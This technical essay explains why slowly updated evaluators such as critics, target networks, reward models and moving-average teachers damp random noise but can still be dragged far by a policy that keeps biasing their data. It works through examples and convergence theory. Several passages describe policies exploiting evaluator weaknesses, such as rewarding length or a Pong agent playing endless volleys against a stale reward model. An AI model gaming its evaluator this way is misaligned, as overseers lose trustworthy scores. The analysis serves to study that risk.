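# Why slow updates filter noise but not a sustained push from a policy that adapts to them

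## The claim, and the arrangement of learners it is about

Many machine-learning systems contain two learners. One produces behaviour, such as a simulated robot's movements or a chatbot's answers, and the other scores it. The first learner trains on the scores, and its behaviour supplies much of the scorer's training data. The pair can cycle without settling, so a common remedy is to update the scorer much more slowly than the learner it scores, which keeps the scorer nearly fixed for long stretches of training. The claim is that slow updates protect the scorer only against random disturbance. A learner that adapts to the scorer and keeps biasing the scorer's data in the same direction can still move it a long way.

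The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of worked examples. A *policy* is the rule that turns a situation into an action, or a question into an answer. A taxi driver's habits about which way to turn at each junction are a policy. A *critic* is a learned estimate of how much future reward a state or an action will bring. If the driver wants short trips, his critic is his estimate of the minutes remaining from each junction. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual formal version. The policy π maps each state to a probability distribution over actions, and the critic approximates Q(s, a), the expected sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following π from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

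Some tasks, such as writing a good essay, have no reward that anyone can write down as a formula. For these, developers train a *reward model* to score outputs, usually using people's choices between pairs of outputs. In this report, "evaluator" means a critic, a reward model, or a slow copy of either.

The *step size*, written η, is the fraction of each new signal that an update takes in. If the driver expects a trip of 30 minutes, the trip takes 40, and his η is 0.1, his estimate rises to 31. If he updates his estimate this way after every trip, it is an *exponential moving average*, a running average that moves a fraction η of the way to each new value, so the influence of old trips gradually fades. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) defines the same average with a decay rate β = 1 − η. In machine learning, such an average is often kept for every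 parameter, or adjustable number, in a network.

The driver can estimate the time from junction A by adding the minutes from A to B to his estimate from B. Critics also learn this way, correcting one of their estimates towards another. In a neural network, however, all the estimates share the same parameters, so a correction at A also shifts the estimate at B, which changes the value the critic was approaching. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this a "runaway target". A *target network* is a delayed or slowly averaged copy of the critic that supplies the estimate at B instead. The driver's equivalent is to consult last month's table on paper while he revises the one in his head.

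### Three ways to have a slow evaluator

In the simplest arrangement, the critic has a smaller step size than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to the critic's current scores before the critic changes much.

Reward models update slowly in the sense that developers retrain them only occasionally, though a single round of retraining can change them a good deal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting chatbots to people's preferences, developers train a reward model and then train the policy to score well with it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes an iterated form in which the updated policy generates new outputs, people annotate them, and developers retrain the reward model on the annotations before training the policy again. The extra rounds are needed because the first reward model learned from the outputs of an untrained policy, most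 of which deserved low scores, and its scores become unreliable as the outputs improve.

The remaining arrangement uses an averaged copy. Lillicrap and colleagues update their target networks by the rule θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, where θ is the learning network's parameters, θ′ is the copy's parameters, and τ is a step size much smaller than 1. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), a widely used method for controlling simulated robots, sets τ to 0.005 on every task. In such a system, the critic itself may learn quickly while the copy follows slowly.

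Language-model developers have recently used averaged copies of a model as teachers. In self-distillation, one model serves as both student and teacher. The student answers a question. The teacher receives the same question plus some help, such as a correct solution or the error message from a failed program, and uses it to rate each word of the student's answer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) and *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) both use a moving average of the student's parameters as the teacher's. The policy, here the student, affects its evaluator more directly than in the other arrangements because its own parameters go into the average.

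### Why designers want it slow, and what the textbooks recommend

There is a good practical case for slow updates. Lillicrap and colleagues argue that slowly changing targets bring the critic's task closer to ordinary supervised learning, where the right answers don't change. When they removed the target networks, learning was very poor in many of their simulated environments. They acknowledge that target networks delay the spread of new value estimates, but judge that the stability far outweighs the delay. *Soft Actor-Critic* reports the same tradeoff. A large τ can make training unstable and a small one makes it slow, but a fairly wide range of values in between works.

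The same pattern appears with teachers. *It Takes Two* (2026), on training language models to respect privacy norms, reports that using the current student as its own teacher was unstable, because the target moved with the policy and could reinforce temporary errors, while a completely fixed teacher became outdated. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) supports its preference for small teacher movements with some algebra. A student tracking a drifting teacher closes the gap at the same rate as it would with a fixed one, but only down to a floor that depends on how far the teacher drifts per update, so a slower teacher gives a lower floor. Reward models pose a similar difficulty. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that a reward function that changes during training is a non-stationary goal for the policy.

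Readers who turn to the theory will find the order reversed in the standard actor-critic method, where the critic is fast and the policy (also called the "actor") is slow. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, recommends a faster learning rate for the critic so that its estimates fit the current policy and the policy's updates are based on accurate values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the fast critic a condition for convergence.

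Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the slow step size becomes negligible next to the fast one as training goes on. The slow parameters are then practically constant while the fast learner adjusts, and the fast parameters have practically settled before the slow ones move much. Swapping which learner is fast gives a different algorithm. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, proved that the swapped version converges in the tabular case, where every state has its own separate entry. The usual order imitates policy iteration, which works out the value of a policy and then improves the policy. The swapped order imitates value iteration, which updates the values as if the policy always took the best action by the present estimates.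 *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024) extends the slow critic beyond tables. Guarantees for slow critics therefore exist, but they have their own conditions and do not follow from a theorem about a fast critic.

Because the swap makes the critic slow, the policy has largely finished reacting to the critic's current scores by the time the critic has changed appreciably. The critic therefore learns from the behaviour of a policy already fitted to those scores.

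### The inference, and the premise it leaves out

The reassurance that people draw from slow updating runs roughly as follows:

1. Each update moves the evaluator only a little.
2. Over many little updates, disturbances average out.
3. Therefore the evaluator stays near its starting point.

For averaged copies the opening step is sound. *LoopRPT* (2026), a training method for language models that run the same layers several times before answering, calls its averaged teacher a "provably slowly moving reference". The proof bounds the distance between one teacher and the next: the closer the decay rate is to 1, the shorter the move. It also shows that a sufficiently small shift in the teacher's parameters leaves the teacher's choice of reference step unchanged. All of this is correct, and all of it concerns small or single moves. A bound on the length of a stride is no bound on the length of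 a walk. (For a reward model retrained in rounds even the opening step is doubtful, since a round may be one large move.)

An update can contain *noise*, a part whose average is zero given everything known beforehand, and a *sustained push*, a part that keeps the same direction on average over many updates. Slow updates average out the noise, but the push accumulates, however small the fraction of it that each update takes in. *EMA-Nesterov* (2026), a paper on faster optimisation, describes the moving average as a low-pass filter, which damps rapid fluctuations and follows the recent trend. The designers want to keep the trend in that setting, but the same filter inside an evaluator will also follow a trend that the policy has created.

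Suppose an averaged copy uses the step size from *Soft Actor-Critic*, τ = 0.005. If it receives independent random values that scatter around its starting point with a spread of one unit, it will wander by about a twentieth of a unit. If the values instead stay one unit to the right of that point, the first update covers only half a per cent of the distance, but a thousand updates cover more than 99 per cent. Training runs often last far longer than that. The push does not have to be large. *BReD* (2026) shows that for moving averages in low-precision arithmetic, a tiny rounding error with a non-zero mean can come to outweigh the random rounding error.

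The third step therefore rests on the unstated premise that the policy's influence on the evaluator averages to zero. There is little reason to expect this, because training moves the policy toward whatever the evaluator scores highly, and a slow evaluator scores much the same things highly from one update to the next. Suppose the trainee marker slightly favours long essays and his pupils notice. Every batch he reads from then on is longer than it would otherwise have been. If he adjusts his idea of a normal essay by only one per cent per essay, he will still arrive at a new idea of normal, and the small adjustments will make the change hard to notice.

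### Moving, and moving wrongly

None of this shows that a slow evaluator becomes less accurate. Whether it moves at all, whether it moves away from the truth, and how fast it moves are separate questions. People tend to conflate them, but evidence on one settles less about the others than one might hope.

Hübotter and colleagues give an example of a teacher moving in a good direction. They trained Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open language model, on competitive programming problems and compared several teachers by the student's best accuracy. The student reached 36.1 per cent when its current version served as the teacher, and training eventually diverged. It reached 48.8 per cent with a teacher frozen at the start and 49.3 with a moving-average teacher that had a step size of 0.01. The gap between the frozen and moving-average teachers is within the error of three runs, though the moving average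 also led in accuracy averaged over training (45.3 against 44.4), where the errors are smaller. The moving-average teacher improved substantially during training, and the student ended up better than that teacher had been at the start. A teacher kept near its starting point would, if anything, have been slightly worse.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, ran the same algorithm on mathematics and got the opposite result. Their teacher has a correct solution in its input, so it writes with more confidence and uses fewer words such as "wait" or "perhaps", and the student learns to do the same. With a moving-average teacher (step size 0.05), answers shortened more sharply and performance fell further than with a frozen one. They interpret this as a feedback loop in which a more confident student is averaged into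 the teacher, which then produces still more confident answers. Such a loop is a sustained push in an identifiable direction. However, they infer the loop from the curves for one model, and the frozen teacher also did damage, so the averaging worsened an existing harm. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A step size of 0.01 reduced general capability compared with freezing the teacher, and 0.05 led to a severe collapse in both safety and capability.

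These experiments differ in task, model and step size, so they don't show which factor decides the direction. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* argues that the speed of learning cannot decide it. Suppose the teacher prefers one of two answers to a question, and we swap which answer counts as correct. The distance between teacher and student stays the same, but training that used to help now harms. Telling improvement from corruption therefore requires some reference outside the pair, not just measurements of how far apart the two learners are or how quickly they converge.

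A reward model that stays fixed can also be inaccurate. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) tested a reward model trained only on comparisons gathered at the beginning. On the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys. The policy had moved into situations that the early comparisons did not cover. Regular retraining on fresh judgements can make a reward model more accurate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation, which means raising a learned score past the point where the true objective stops improving, tended to decrease over successive rounds.

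Under the same push, halving the step size η roughly doubles the number of updates the evaluator needs to cover a given distance, which is enough protection if training ends before then. But a smaller η slows all movement equally, including the movement designers want. In *It Takes Two*, the teacher lagged behind the student when η was 0.0001, the slow end of the range tested, and the results were worse than at 0.001.

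## What a slow average removes and what it lets through

After each essay, the trainee marker updates the length he thinks normal, w, by the rule w ← w + η(x − w), where x is the essay's length and η is the step size. Suppose the average length of his pupils' essays then rises by b and stays there. Each essay differs from this new average by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which is the typical size of the difference. If he measures length from the old normal, w starts at zero and every x is b plus noise.

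### The push arrives whole and the noise does not

Each update keeps a fraction 1 − η of the old w and adds ηx. The latest essay therefore has weight η in the average, the one before it η(1 − η), the one before that η(1 − η)², and so on. After n essays, these weights add up to 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows.

Every essay contains the same b, so the mean of w is b multiplied by the sum of the weights. It covers about 63 per cent of the distance to b in the first 1/η essays and eventually covers the rest. The noise adds up differently, because independent deviations partly cancel. Their variances add, and each one counts in proportion to the square of its weight:

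σ²η²(1 + (1 − η)² + (1 − η)⁴ + …) = σ²η/(2 − η)

Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, course notes on a method factories use to spot shifts in production, derives the same result. A sustained push eventually passes through the average in full because the weights add up to 1, while the variance of the noise shrinks because the squares of the weights add up to only about η/2.

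Take σ = 1 and b = 0.2, so that the pupils' push is a fifth of the ordinary scatter between essays. At η = 0.1, the noise left in w has a standard deviation of 0.23, enough to hide the push. At η = 0.01 it is 0.071, and the push is 2.8 times as large. At η = 0.001 it is 0.022, and the push is 8.9 times as large. Slowing the learner therefore makes the push stand out more, but it also delays the push's effect on the marker. To cover 63 per cent of the distance, w needs about 100 essays at η = 0.01 and about 1,000 at η = 0.001.

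Changing the shape of the average doesn't keep out a sustained push. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies averages of a language model's recent parameters, taken before developers compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely. It splits the parameters at each step into a mean path, the average over many repeated training runs, and a zero-mean fluctuation. Averaging makes the model lag behind the mean path and shrinks the fluctuation. For an exponential average with η = 0.01 and a long history, the paper's formulas give a lag of 99 steps and leave half a per cent of the fluctuation's variance. A flat average of the last 199 versions gives the same two figures. The paper also derives the averages that leave the least noise for any given lag. In all of these averages the weights add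 up to 1, so a constant push still passes through in full.

The lag is the only protection against a steady push, but designers of averages usually want to get rid of it. In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) prove in a simplified model of training that a plain average can, early on, still be nearly as far from its goal as it was at the start. They correct this by adding back a gradually shrinking multiple of the distance the parameters have travelled. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the corrected average reached good performance sooner than the ordinary one. This is an improvement for a model learning from good data, but it would give up some of the delay that protects an evaluator from its policy's push.

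### Disturbances that come and go

The pupils' influence need not be constant. They might write longer essays for a month and shorter ones the next. Engineers handle such cases by asking what an average does to a regular wave. The output is a wave of the same period but a smaller height, and the ratio of the two heights is the *gain*. Physics notes from the University of Illinois find it by substituting a wave into the update rule. In the present notation, the result is

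gain = η / √(1 − 2(1 − η) cos ω + (1 − η)²), where ω = 2π/period.

A constant is a wave that never turns, with ω = 0. The square root is then equal to η and the gain is 1. At the other extreme, the signal changes sign at every step. A University of Waterloo example feeds the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 into an average with η = 0.5, and the output settles into swings a third as large. With smaller step sizes, the gains are:

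| Period of the disturbance | Gain at η = 0.01 | Gain at η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 100 steps | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 steps | 85% | 16% |
| 10,000 steps | 99.8% | 85% |
| Constant | 100% | 100% |

Making the learner ten times slower moves each figure down a row, so a disturbance must be ten times as long to get through equally well. The bottom row doesn't change.

The boundary between what passes and what doesn't is also blurred, because filters of this kind separate neighbouring frequencies poorly (*Recursive Filters*, a chapter of *The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing*). The chapter's formula puts the conventional cutoff, where the gain has fallen to 71 per cent, at a period of about 625 steps for η = 0.01. In the chapter's example, the signal is a slow curve with a rapid burst added, and an average with η = 0.05 keeps the curve and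 removes most of the burst. Running the signal through four such averages in a row removes fast disturbances more thoroughly, but a constant still passes through undiminished.

Some common training methods even enlarge the steady part. Momentum, a standard addition to neural-network training, adds a fraction p of the previous update to the next one. In the version that *On the Performance Analysis of Momentum Method* (2024) calls a low-pass gain filter, each new gradient (the direction of change computed from the latest data) enters at full size. This version multiplies a constant gradient by 1/(1 − p), and UC San Diego's *One-pole low-pass filter* gives the same formula. At the common setting of p = 0.9, a constant gradient grows tenfold and an alternating one shrinks to about half. Developers can offset the tenfold increase with a smaller step size, but the multiplier for the steady part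 is still 19 times the multiplier for the alternating part.

Training experiments show how much a slow component can matter even when faster fluctuations hide it. *EMA-Nesterov* compared two ways of predicting where a small language model's parameters were heading. Extrapolating along the latest update sharply raised the model's error, while extrapolating along an average of past updates did not. The average used a step size of 0.005, as do the target networks in *Soft Actor-Critic*.

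Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, studied networks that fit their training examples early but get unseen examples right only much later. They suspected that the slow part of the gradients was responsible for the late improvement, so they took the average of the last 100 gradients, multiplied it by five and added it to each new gradient. On a modular arithmetic task, the network then reached 95 per cent accuracy in 2,940 iterations instead of 39,890. Training on the slow part alone was slower and unstable, so the fast part was useful too. The network had two layers and the task was artificial, so the speed-up may not carry over to large models.

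### A learner with nothing to pull it back

In the marker's rule, w moves towards the essays he reads, so it stops moving on average once it reaches b. Some learners have no such stopping point. Suppose the marker instead keeps a bonus, w, for long essays and adjusts it after each one by a small amount that is positive on average, however large the bonus already is. His rule is now w ← w + η(b + noise).

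After n steps, the push has moved w by ηbn. The noise has contributed n independent changes, each with variance η²σ², so its total variance is η²σ²n and its standard deviation is ησ√n. The two are equal when bn = σ√n, which gives

n = (σ/b)².

The step size η scales the push and the noise equally, so it doesn't change their ratio. With σ = 1 and b = 0.2, the push overtakes the noise after 25 steps, whether η is 0.01 or 0.001. After 10,000 steps at η = 0.01, the push has moved w by 20 units and the noise has moved it by about one. At η = 0.001, the figures are 2 and 0.1, so the push is still 20 times as large as the noise.

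We can also compare how long noise and the push take to move w a fixed distance. At η = 0.01, noise alone needs about 10,000 steps to give w a standard deviation of one unit, and the push needs 500 steps to move it by one unit. At η = 0.001, these become 1,000,000 and 5,000 steps. Making the learner ten times slower therefore delays the noise a hundredfold but the push only tenfold, which is why slow updates work so well when noise is the main problem.

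The moving average behaves in nearly the same way at first, before w has moved far enough for the pull to matter. At η = 0.01, the push and the noise contribute about equally to w after about 25 steps, each a little under 0.045. Later, the average settles around b, while the learner without a pull keeps moving for as long as the push lasts. Both calculations hold b fixed, but in real training a change in w can alter the policy and so make b smaller or larger.

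### Surprises and expected changes

A policy's data rarely consist of a constant push plus independent noise, but probability theory has a more general way to separate the push from the noise. A *martingale* is a sequence whose next change averages zero, given everything so far. The usual example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. According to 2012 lecture notes from LTCC, a graduate mathematics programme in London, the word once meant the betting system of doubling one's stake after each loss. Jean Ville gave it the mathematical sense in 1939, and Joseph Doob later wrote the first systematic account.

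*Doob's decomposition* splits any sequence with finite averages, in exactly one way, into its starting value, a martingale and a predictable part. *Special semimartingale*, a post on the mathematics blog Almost Sure, describes how to calculate them. The predictable part is the running total of the average change expected at each step, given the past. The differences between the actual and expected changes add up to the martingale. "Predictable" here means only that the past determines the value, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

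Suppose the policy stays fixed while it produces a batch of data for the evaluator. Let m be the average signal that this policy produces, which is determined before the batch arrives. Under the moving-average rule, the expected change in the evaluator is η(m − w), which goes into the predictable part. The rest of the change, η(x − m), is the surprise and goes into the martingale.

This split extends the √n result to surprises that are not independent. Successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated even when they depend on each other, so their variances still add. If each surprise in x has a variance of at most σ², the sum of the surprises fed into w over n updates has a standard deviation of at most ησ√n. This limit holds even if the policy makes its data noisier at some times than at others.

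The policy also can't create a push just by choosing when to be noisy. Lindqvist (2021) proves in *Martingale summary* that multiplying each change in a martingale by an amount chosen beforehand produces another martingale. A gambler therefore can't make a fair game favourable by varying the stakes from round to round, provided the number of rounds is fixed and the stakes are limited. Likewise, the policy must change the average signal m to push w under this rule.

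A sustained push has to be predictable and also keep roughly the same direction for a long time. The alternating sequence in the Waterloo example is perfectly predictable, but it isn't dangerous, because a slow average removes nearly all of it.

The push doesn't have to go in the same direction in every training run. Suppose that in half of all runs the pupils discover that the marker likes long essays, in the other half they discover that he likes short ones, and they keep writing accordingly. The average over runs is zero, so Wang and colleagues' split, which compares each run with that average, would count the entire difference as fluctuation. Yet within any one run, w moves steadily to +b or −b, and slowing the marker down doesn't stop it. Doob's decomposition puts this movement in the predictable part because it calculates the expected change from the history of the run in progress,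 which makes it more useful for judging whether an evaluator is safe in a particular run.

### Where the filter argument holds

Treating a slow evaluator as a low-pass filter is sound when the disturbance is fast and averages to zero. The random choice of examples for each batch fits this description, as do human raters' mistakes if they are equally likely to go either way. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) found that averaging a network's parameters made it much more robust to wrong labels in its training data, working about as well as methods designed for that purpose. The paper attributes this to averaging making the network less likely to memorise wrong labels. The noise formula does not show that averaging would help if the labels were all wrong in the same direction.

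The argument can also fail for influences that are random but change slowly. The variance formula assumes that each deviation is independent of the last. Suppose the pupils follow fashions, so that 500 long essays are followed by 500 short ones. These swings may average to zero over the years, but at η = 0.01 the marker follows most of each one. To filter them out, he needs a step size well below 0.001, which makes him correspondingly slow to learn anything else.

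No adjustment of this kind removes a constant push. A high-pass filter, the opposite of a slow average, blocks constants and lets fast changes through. The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing lists removing constants among its uses. But an evaluator built this way would be of little use, because anything that stayed true for long enough would fade from its scores. That includes changes the marker ought to learn, such as longer essays under a syllabus that now demands more. A slow average follows those changes, but it follows essays written to exploit his weakness for length just as closely.

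## What two-timescale theory guarantees

During training, the pupils adjust their essays to the marker's current idea of a normal length, and he updates that idea based on their essays. *Stochastic approximation* is the study of procedures that solve an equation by small corrections when every measurement is noisy. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro began the subject in 1951, and in 1997 Vivek Borkar extended it to pairs of learners like these, which affect each other and move at different speeds.

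### Two coupled updates

Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates his scheme before generalising it. Write u for the policy's parameters, w for the evaluator's, and αₙ and ηₙ for their step sizes at update n:

u ← u + αₙ(f(u, w) + noise)

w ← w + ηₙ(d(u, w) + noise)

Here f is the average direction in which training moves the policy, given the current evaluator, and d is the average direction in which the policy's data move the evaluator. Both step sizes shrink during training, and ηₙ shrinks faster, so ηₙ/αₙ goes to zero.

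As described earlier, w then hardly changes in the time that u needs to adjust. We can therefore hold w constant and replace the policy's many small, noisy steps by a smooth path, the solution of the differential equation du/dt = f(u, w). Suppose that for each w this path always ends at the same place, λ(w). Over the much longer stretches in which w does move, u stays close to λ(w), so we can put λ(w) in place of u in the evaluator's update. The evaluator then follows

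dw/dt = d(λ(w), w).

The right-hand side is the *averaged drift*, the evaluator's expected update once the policy has settled with the evaluator held at its current value. If solutions of this equation converge from every starting point to a single rest point w*, then by the theorem the policy and evaluator converge to λ(w*) and w* with probability one.

Suppose the marker starts out thinking 500 words is normal, and gives his best marks to essays about 20 words longer than his current normal, w. The pupils soon work this out and write w + 20 words on average, up to a limit of 700, the most anyone can finish in the time allowed. His update is still η(x − w), so the averaged drift is 20 words while w is below 680 and 700 − w after that, which makes 700 the only rest point.

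The averaged drift in this equation no longer includes the random scatter between essays, but it still includes the pupils' response λ(w), which determines where the marker ends up. The theorem guarantees that he will arrive at 700 whether he began at 500 or 300, not that he will stay near his starting point. With a fixed step size of 0.01, he reaches 680 after about 900 essays. With 0.001, he needs about 9,000.

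Sharper versions of the theorem don't help a designer who wants the marker to stay at 500. *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Pattathil, 2018) proves a high-probability bound on how the two learners behave relative to the limiting equations. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) shows that, under suitable conditions, the mean squared error after t updates shrinks almost as fast as 1/t, where the best earlier rate for the unmodified scheme was t^(−2/3). This error is the distance from the solution, which for the marker is 700, so a faster rate makes his arrival there more certain.

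### What the separation of speeds does achieve

Running two learners at different speeds can make an unstable pair stable. Vidyasagar gives the example of actor-critic methods, where the joint differential equation for the two learners isn't stable when they run at the same speed but is stable when one is sufficiently faster.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let the policy be a single number u that moves toward the evaluator's number w at the rate du/dt = w − u. Let w change at the rate dw/dt = ε(2w − 3u), where ε is the evaluator's relative speed. At ε = 1, u and w oscillate with growing amplitude. For any ε below 1/2, both settle at zero. When ε is very small, u nearly equals w before w changes much, so the averaged drift of w is ε(2w − 3w) = −εw, which returns w to zero.

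If the signs in the evaluator's rule are reversed, so that dw/dt = ε(3u − 2w), the averaged drift becomes +εw and w moves away from zero at every value of ε. Slowing the evaluator removed the cycles in the first case because the policy's lag caused them. Here the policy's settled response pushes w away from zero, so a smaller ε only makes w move away more slowly.

### Why the step sizes must sum to infinity

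The theorem requires both sequences of step sizes to satisfy the *Robbins-Monro conditions*. For the evaluator, these are

Σηₙ = ∞ and Σηₙ² < ∞.

If the squared step sizes ηₙ² have a finite sum, the combined noise from all remaining updates eventually becomes negligible, because each update adds noise with variance proportional to ηₙ².

The other condition ensures that the learner can move far enough. Suppose the marker used the step sizes 1, 1/4, 1/9, ..., which add up to about 1.64. A steady push of 20 words could then move him only about 33 words on average, however long he kept marking. This would protect him from the pupils, but it would also stop him from reaching a correct standard 100 words away. Convergence from any starting point requires removing this limit, which also allows a sustained push to move the learner any distance. With the step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., whose sum has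 no limit, the same push moves him from 500 to 680 words in about 4,550 updates.

Step sizes that add up to infinity can still move the marker very little in a run of realistic length. Bhatnagar and colleagues list 1/((n + 2) log(n + 2)) among the step sizes that a slow critic may use. These add up to infinity, but the first million add up to only about 3.4, which would move the marker by 68 words. The number of updates he would need to reach 680 has more than 1,500 digits. Such a schedule protects him in practice, but it also leaves him almost unable to learn anything new after the early updates.

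Deep-learning systems often use fixed step sizes instead, such as the 0.005 in *Soft Actor-Critic*. These violate the condition on the squares, so the slow learner keeps fluctuating around its rest point and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But fixed steps can still move the slow learner a long way. With a step size of 0.005, the marker would move from 500 to 680 words in 1,800 updates.

The separation of speeds can also be weak for a long time. In Bhatnagar and colleagues' examples, the policy's step size is only about 14 times the critic's after a million updates. Treating the policy as fully settled is then an approximation that improves very slowly.

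### The best case for a slow critic

The usual actor-critic method updates the critic faster than the actor and resembles policy iteration. The averaged drift shows why the method resembles value iteration when the actor updates faster, a version Bhatnagar and colleagues call *critic-actor*.

Take the taxi driver's table of minutes, with later minutes counting for less by a factor γ at each junction. For any given table V, his policy quickly settles on the turn that looks shortest. The slow critic's averaged drift at junction i is then

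min over turns [minutes to the next junction + γV(next junction)] − V(i).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the worst entry in the table is wrong by 10 minutes. The first term in the bracket is a real driving time, so it adds no error. The second is 0.9 times an entry that is wrong by at most 10 minutes, so each bracket is wrong by at most 9 minutes. Taking the smallest bracket cannot increase that bound. The drift therefore shrinks the largest error in the table, and the only rest point is the correct table. Here the policy steadily pushes the critic toward those correct values.

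This result depends on several features of the set-up. The driving times come from the road, and the critic's estimates cannot change them. Each junction has its own entry, so correcting one does not change the others. The proof also assumes that every junction, and every turn at every junction, receives some lasting share of the updates. Otherwise, the driver could avoid a junction for ever because its entry is too pessimistic, and the entry would never be corrected.

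Under these conditions, Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges with probability one to values within any chosen margin of the best possible. They confine the policy's parameters to a fixed range, which leaves its choices slightly random. This randomness causes the margin, which shrinks as the range widens.

The guarantee is weaker when the critic doesn't store a separate estimate for each state in a table. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* studies a linear critic, which scores each state by a weighted sum of its features. The driver might estimate the remaining minutes from the distance and the number of traffic lights. The policy then converges to a local maximum of an objective that includes an error term from the critic's approximation. The critic converges to the *projected Bellman* solution for that policy, which means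 that if it recalculates its estimates by looking one step ahead and then takes the closest ones its features allow, it gets the same estimates back. The policy and critic end up consistent with each other, but the policy need not be the best one.

The paper also gives a rate for finite runs. To bring the critic's average squared error below ε, the method needs roughly ε to the power −2.08 samples. The error here is the distance from the right critic for the *current* policy, so it can be small while both learners are moving a long way. In the example that gives this rate, the step sizes shrink as t to the power −0.5 for the policy and −0.51 for the critic. If they start out equal, the policy's is only about 15 per cent larger after a million updates. (With an exponent of exactly −0.5, the squares have no finite sum, so this choice falls outside the paper's theorem on convergence with probability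 one.)

In experiments on three standard control tasks, the slow critic had the highest average reward of the methods compared, but on two of the tasks its lead over the ordinary actor-critic was smaller than the reported standard errors. The experiments still suggest that a slow critic is workable when the environment supplies the reward. Neither of these proofs covers neural networks or a reward model that learns from judgements of the policy's own outputs.

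### The assumptions, and which of them recent work relaxes

Borkar assumes that both learners' parameters remain bounded, and notes that this usually needs a separate proof. The assumption rules out learners like the marker whose bonus for long essays grew without limit. Vidyasagar proves boundedness, provided that both learners' equations pull the parameters back towards the solution from any distance.

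Mahadevan and colleagues derive this result for *Markovian* data, in which each item depends on the one before, as a taxi's next junction depends on its current one. Earlier results for such data either left out the mutual influence between the learners or used projection, putting the parameters back whenever they left a chosen region. The new proof includes the mutual influence and doesn't use projection. It shows that the fast learner's parameters can never be much larger than the largest values the slow learner's parameters have reached so far. It then uses the condition that the averaged drift leads back towards the origin when parameter values are enormous.

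Bounded means only that each run has some finite limit, which may be very large, so a bounded value can still move far from its start. The marker who goes from 500 to 700 words, for example, is bounded throughout.

The theorem also assumes that each evaluator w has one settled policy λ(w), and that a small change in w causes only a proportionate change in λ(w). Neural-network policies can easily break this assumption, since training may end at any of several local optima. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Differential Inclusions* (2011) allows the fast learner to end up somewhere in a set instead of at a single point. *Stochastic recursive inclusion in two timescales* (2015) covers fast learners that minimise a function with several minima. Borkar's 2024 paper allows a fast learner that never settles but keeps circulating in some steady pattern.

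These results replace the single averaged drift with a set of possible drifts. The slow learner follows a *differential inclusion*, which requires only that its velocity belong to the set at each moment. Borkar leaves open which of these drifts occur. He considers the idea that small amounts of noise might favour some of them, but judges it too ambitious for this scheme because the noise shrinks too fast.

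The remaining assumption is that the noise averages zero given the past. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because any predictable part of the noise can be counted as part of f or d. Vidyasagar allows errors whose average is not zero, and notes that two of the earliest papers in the field did too. But this can't extend to a constant push, because adding a constant to d gives another problem of the same form with a different rest point, and the learner will converge to that point instead.

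When the data are Markovian, it also matters whether the policy can change the process that produces them. Mahadevan and colleagues assume a data process with one long-run distribution, and in their main application the algorithm learns values from data gathered by a separate policy. This assumption hardly restricts the essay example, because each essay depends on the question, some chance and the pupil's current habits, and the habits can go into the update rule as u. It matters more for the taxi, because the driver's policy determines which junctions he visits next. Borkar's version lets the chances of moving from one state to another depend on both learners' current values, but it assumes boundedness.

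### When something steers the fast process

In the theory so far, the data depend only on the two learners' parameters and on chance. In 2006, Borkar introduced a more general case for a single learner, called *controlled Markov noise*, in which the data also depend on the actions of another process. The theory doesn't specify how those actions are selected. *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise* (Karmakar and Bhatnagar, 2015) extends this to two learners. Vladimir Gaitsgory's work on averaging in control systems gives the same kind of description for fast processes without noise.

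Karmakar and Bhatnagar hold both learners' parameters fixed and consider every rule for choosing actions that doesn't change over time, including random ones. Each rule leads to some long-run frequency for each combination of state and action. Averaging the learner's update over these frequencies gives a drift, and the drifts from all the rules form the set of *attainable drifts*. The set is convex, so any mixture of two attainable drifts is also attainable. The slow learner again follows a differential inclusion, and its velocity can be any member of the set and can change from moment to moment.

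Suppose each pupil has only two actions: a plain essay of 500 words or a padded one of 600. If the pupils pad a fraction q of their essays, the average length is 500 + 100q, and the marker's averaged drift is 500 + 100q − w. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the attainable drifts at each value of w form an interval:

| Marker's current normal, w | Attainable drifts |
|---|---|
| 500 words | 0 to +100 |
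| 550 words | −50 to +50 |
| 600 words | −100 to 0 |

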